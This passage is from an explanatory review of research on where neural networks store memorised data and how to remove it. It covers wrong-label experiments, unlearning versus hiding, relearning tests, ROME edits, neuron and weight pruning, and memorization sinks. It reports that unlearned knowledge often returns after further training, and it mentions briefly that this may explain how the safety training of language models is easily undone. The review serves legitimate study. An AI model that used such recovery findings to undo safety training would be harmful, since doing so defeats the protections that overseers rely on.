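The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-9 before and after this step. For mislabelled images, accuracy is the share to which the network gives the wrong label it was trained on. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

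| Dataset | Mislabelled images (before / after) | Clean training images (before / after) | New images (before / after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% / 3.1% | 99.9% / 90.8% | 79.3% / 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% / 0.1% | 100% / 99.2% | 99.0% / 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% / 1.4% | 99.9% / 95.8% | 89.5% / 89.6% |

The 3.1% for CIFAR-10 is close to what we would expect from a network trained without the wrong labels. After the reserved neurons are switched off, the network misclassifies 17.3% of new images. If it spread those errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would predict any particular wrong label about 2% of the time.

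Most of the clean images that the network lost were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled in the original dataset, so it had probably memorised them as well. Removing the deliberate errors therefore removes these too. Enlarging the general share from 10% to 60% of the neurons raised accuracy on clean training images from 84.2% to 93.0%, but it also let more memorisation into that share, and the proportion of wrong labels that survived rose from 2.9% to 4.9%. Two comparison networks, one with ordinary dropout and one with most of its connections removed, still memorised over 99% of the wrong labels, so having few active neurons does not by itself prevent memorisation.

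This result, like the Edinburgh control experiment that forced wrong labels into two layers, shows where a network can store memories when training restricts their location, but not where it stores them in ordinary training.

### Hiding a memory or erasing it

All of these experiments count the wrong answers a network still gives, but removal might mean more than correcting those answers. Suppose someone replaces the first three layers of the toy model. The job sentence then scores +1, so the model answers "positive". But layer 4 still contains the neuron that recognises the sentence and lowers its score by 2. If the model had never learned the wrong label, the score would be +3.

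An experimenter can look for what remains of a memory in several ways:

- **Probes.** If a probe can recover the random wrong labels from the edited model's hidden states, on examples it was not trained on, then some of the memory is left. If it can't, the memory may still be in weights that the edited model no longer activates.
- **Paraphrases.** An edit may block a memory for one wording only. This check suits facts better than wrong labels, because a model that calls "I love that you found a new job" negative may never have done the same for a paraphrase.
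- **Relearning.** The experimenter trains the edited model a little further and measures how fast the memory returns. In the toy model, a new push of just over 1 restores the wrong answer after the edit, whereas a model that never learned the label needs a push of more than 3.

A relearning test needs a comparison of this kind, since any model can learn a wrong label if taught it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses a model retrained without the unwanted data as the ideal. Harmless further training should not bring the data back in such a model, but it tends to in models that have only been through unlearning (methods that remove the influence of chosen training data). Random wrong labels suit this test because relearning half of them gives no clue to the other half. If the other half also returns, the model must have kept some information about those labels.

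Dankers and Titov argue that local edits can leave part of a memory behind, because the unedited layers still hold it. They consider this fairly harmless for facts about cities but worrying for personal information, and suggest it may be one reason people can so easily undo the safety training of language models. Their argument is an inference from their layer experiments, and they did not test whether the wrong labels could be recovered after a local edit.

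Relearning tests on larger models make the inference plausible:

- In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning reduced the score of the language model Yi-6B from 78.9 to 0, and further training brought it back to 78.2. Special prompts and compression of the weights did not recover the information, so a test that only questioned the model would have judged the removal a success.
- *Erase or Hide?* (2025) removed a set of facts from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, then retrained it on 10% or 30% of them. The model also recovered many of the facts that were not in the retraining data. In most cases, facts returned even after retraining on harmless data.

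The second result is stronger evidence, because retraining on the removed material itself may simply teach it again. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises this objection and finds that the success of relearning depends heavily on whether the new data has the same format as the removed data, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that a memory is gone.

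### Does finding a memory show where to edit?

It seems natural to find the layer that stores a memory and then edit that layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much a layer contributed to the right answer. They then edited the same layer with ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit as

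$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new answer. If an edit raises it from 0.02 to 0.98, the score is 0.96 / 0.98 = 0.98.

Tracing did not help in choosing a layer to edit. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect (correlation −0.13). In most layers, the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results increased this to 94.8%.

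ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so this comparison left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated it with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. They tested only two models and short English statements of fact.

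Their explanation is that an edit can override what other layers have contributed. In the toy model, an edit that adds 8 to the job sentence's score in layer 4 changes the final score from −5 to +3, which is what it would be without the memory. All the neurons that lowered the sentence's score are still there, and the score after layer 3 is still −3. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the memory, and it may not have erased anything.

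This criticism applies less to layer swapping, because the replacement layers were not designed to cancel the memory. But it does mean that a layer with a low swapping score could still be a good place to override a wrong label.

### Finding the neurons behind a passage

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested whether existing methods can find the neurons responsible for a memorised text. To create memories in known places, they first took 156 sentences about things that became well known only in 2021, after the models' training data was collected, and taught a model each sentence by changing a small random selection of its feed-forward weights. The best of five methods, Hard Concrete, learns which neurons to switch off together instead of scoring each one separately. When training had changed 0.1% of the neurons and the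 method could select 0.5%, it found more than 80% of the changed neurons in three of four models.

No one knows which neurons store the passages that models memorised in pretraining, so Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons that each method selected and counted how many tokens of the passage the model still predicted correctly. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons selected by Hard Concrete reduced accuracy on the target passage by 57.7 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for random neurons. It also reduced accuracy on other memorised passages by 14.7 points. A more selective method reduced accuracy on other passages by only 4.9 points, but on the target by just 32.3. Among the other passages, accuracy fell most on those related to the target. Erasing one postal address, for example, made the model worse at recalling others. The method may have selected neurons imprecisely,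 or the model may really use the same neurons for similar texts.

One of their experiments compares removing a few neurons from many layers with removing many neurons from one layer. GPT2-XL has 48 layers with 6,400 feed-forward neurons each. The researchers switched off the top 0.1% of neurons in each of 47 layers, about 300 in total, and then the same number in a single layer. Spreading the removal across layers erased far more of the target passage. The only exception was layer 1, where removing 300 neurons also badly damaged the other memorised passages.

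### Removing chosen weights

Removing individual weights can be more precise than switching off a neuron, which disables every connection that leaves it, including those that other tasks need. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 ways to prevent or remove memorisation. The most successful, BalancedSubnet, learns which weights to delete so that the model can no longer reproduce the memorised text, with a penalty for choosing weights that matter for other text. The table shows some results for Pythia-6.9B, where lower figures are better in both columns.

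| Method | What it removes | Memorised passages still recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.3% | 19.5 |
| Hard Concrete | Neurons | 13.7% | 27.0 |
| Greedy search | Weights | 1.4% | 34.6 |
| Subnet (no penalty) | Weights | 3.2% | 29.4 |
| BalancedSubnet | Weights | 6.5% | 22.7 |

Maini and colleagues' greedy search removed the most passages but did the most damage of these methods. BalancedSubnet increased perplexity by about 17% and took less than four minutes.

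The experiment most similar to training on wrong labels used a four-layer model trained on number sequences, some of which contained small random errors. The model reproduced 34.7% of the faulty sequences. BalancedSubnet reduced this to 0.06%, while accuracy on new sequences fell from 97.0% to 96.1%. Training the whole model further on the corrected sequences and the rest of the data took about four times as long, but the model then reproduced no faulty sequences and lost no accuracy, so selecting weights wasn't necessary here. Example-tied dropout prevented memorisation, but accuracy on new number sequences fell to 41.6%, and the version trained on Wikipedia text failed completely.

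All of these methods need a list of the memories to remove. Eichin and colleagues also need one to zero influential weights, and they leave open how this affects robustness. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, need no such list because they use the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss bends when the weights move in a given direction.

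A single memorised example has high curvature in some direction, but the direction differs between examples. If one example out of 1,000 has a curvature of 100 in a direction that affects no other example, the average curvature in that direction is 0.1. If all 1,000 examples have a curvature of 1 in the same direction, the average is 1. Directions that matter for only one memorised example therefore look flat when curvature is averaged over the whole dataset.

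To find them, the researchers write each feed-forward weight matrix as a sum of simple components and estimate the curvature of each:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad \Pi_{ij} = \lambda_i \mu_j.$$

Here $v_j$ is a direction in the inputs to the matrix, and $u_i$ is a direction in the gradients at its output. The numbers $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$ measure how strongly these directions occur in a sample of ordinary training data, and $C_{ij}$ is the weight of the pair $(u_i, v_j)$ in the matrix. The method keeps the components with the highest estimated curvature $\Pi_{ij}$ and deletes the rest.

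Merullo and colleagues studied a 12-layer vision transformer trained on the image dataset ImageNet with 10% wrong labels. Editing the feed-forward parts of only the first and last layers reduced the share of wrong labels it reproduced from over 80% to 3.5%. This may not contradict Dankers and Titov's finding that many layers must change, because they changed only consecutive layers and never tested such a pair. The vision transformer also had no pretraining on other data, and deleting components can be more disruptive than swapping layers. It is unknown whether a similar pair of edits would work on a fine-tuned text classifier.

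In the 7-billion-parameter language model OLMo-2, the method removed about as much of a chosen set of memorised passages as BalancedSubnet did. It removed far more memorised passages outside that set than BalancedSubnet, and with lower perplexity. However, the model also became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, which perplexity alone would not have revealed. It could still reason logically and answer questions about facts given in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual recall depend on the same kind of narrow, specialised directions as memorised text.

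### Confining memories during training

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, argue that removing memorised text after training has a basic limit, because a model often memorises ordinary text with the same components it uses for language in general. They trained one model on 100 children's stories repeated 128 times, and another on 100 stories with random tokens attached. Removing neurons afterwards did more damage to the first model. They consider the random tokens closer to label noise than ordinary stories are, so wrong labels may be among the easier memories to remove.

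Assigning the memories to certain neurons did not by itself solve the problem. The researchers allowed repeated stories to change only one group of neurons, the memory neurons, and all other text to change only the rest. This model predicted new text worse than a normal one, since most of its neurons could not learn from the repeated stories. Removing the memory neurons made its predictions even worse, because the other neurons had learned to work with them present, despite never training on the repeated text.

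Memorization sinks are similar to example-tied dropout. In the main small experiment, 70% of the feed-forward neurons were always active and learned from every text. The other 30% formed a shared pool, and each text activated its own selection from it, the same one at every repetition. In normal training, a model partly forgets a repeated text while learning from others and then relearns it, which spreads the memory through the network. Each neuron in the pool is inactive for most other texts, so it keeps what it has learned and the rest of the model doesn't come to depend on it.

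Removing the pool raised the loss on the repeated stories from nearly zero to about two thirds of the loss in a model that had not memorised them. The edited model still predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained one. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the pool closed at least half the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. A substantial part of the memorisation therefore remained in the shared neurons or in other parts of the model.

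The method also needs to recognise a repeated text each time it occurs. It tolerated recognition errors in 10% of cases but worked much worse with errors in 50%. Recognising repeats would be easy in the fine-tuning experiments with wrong labels, where every example has a fixed place in the dataset, but is harder in pretraining, where copies may differ slightly. Ghosal and colleagues have not yet tested whether someone deliberately trying to extract the removed texts could still recover them.
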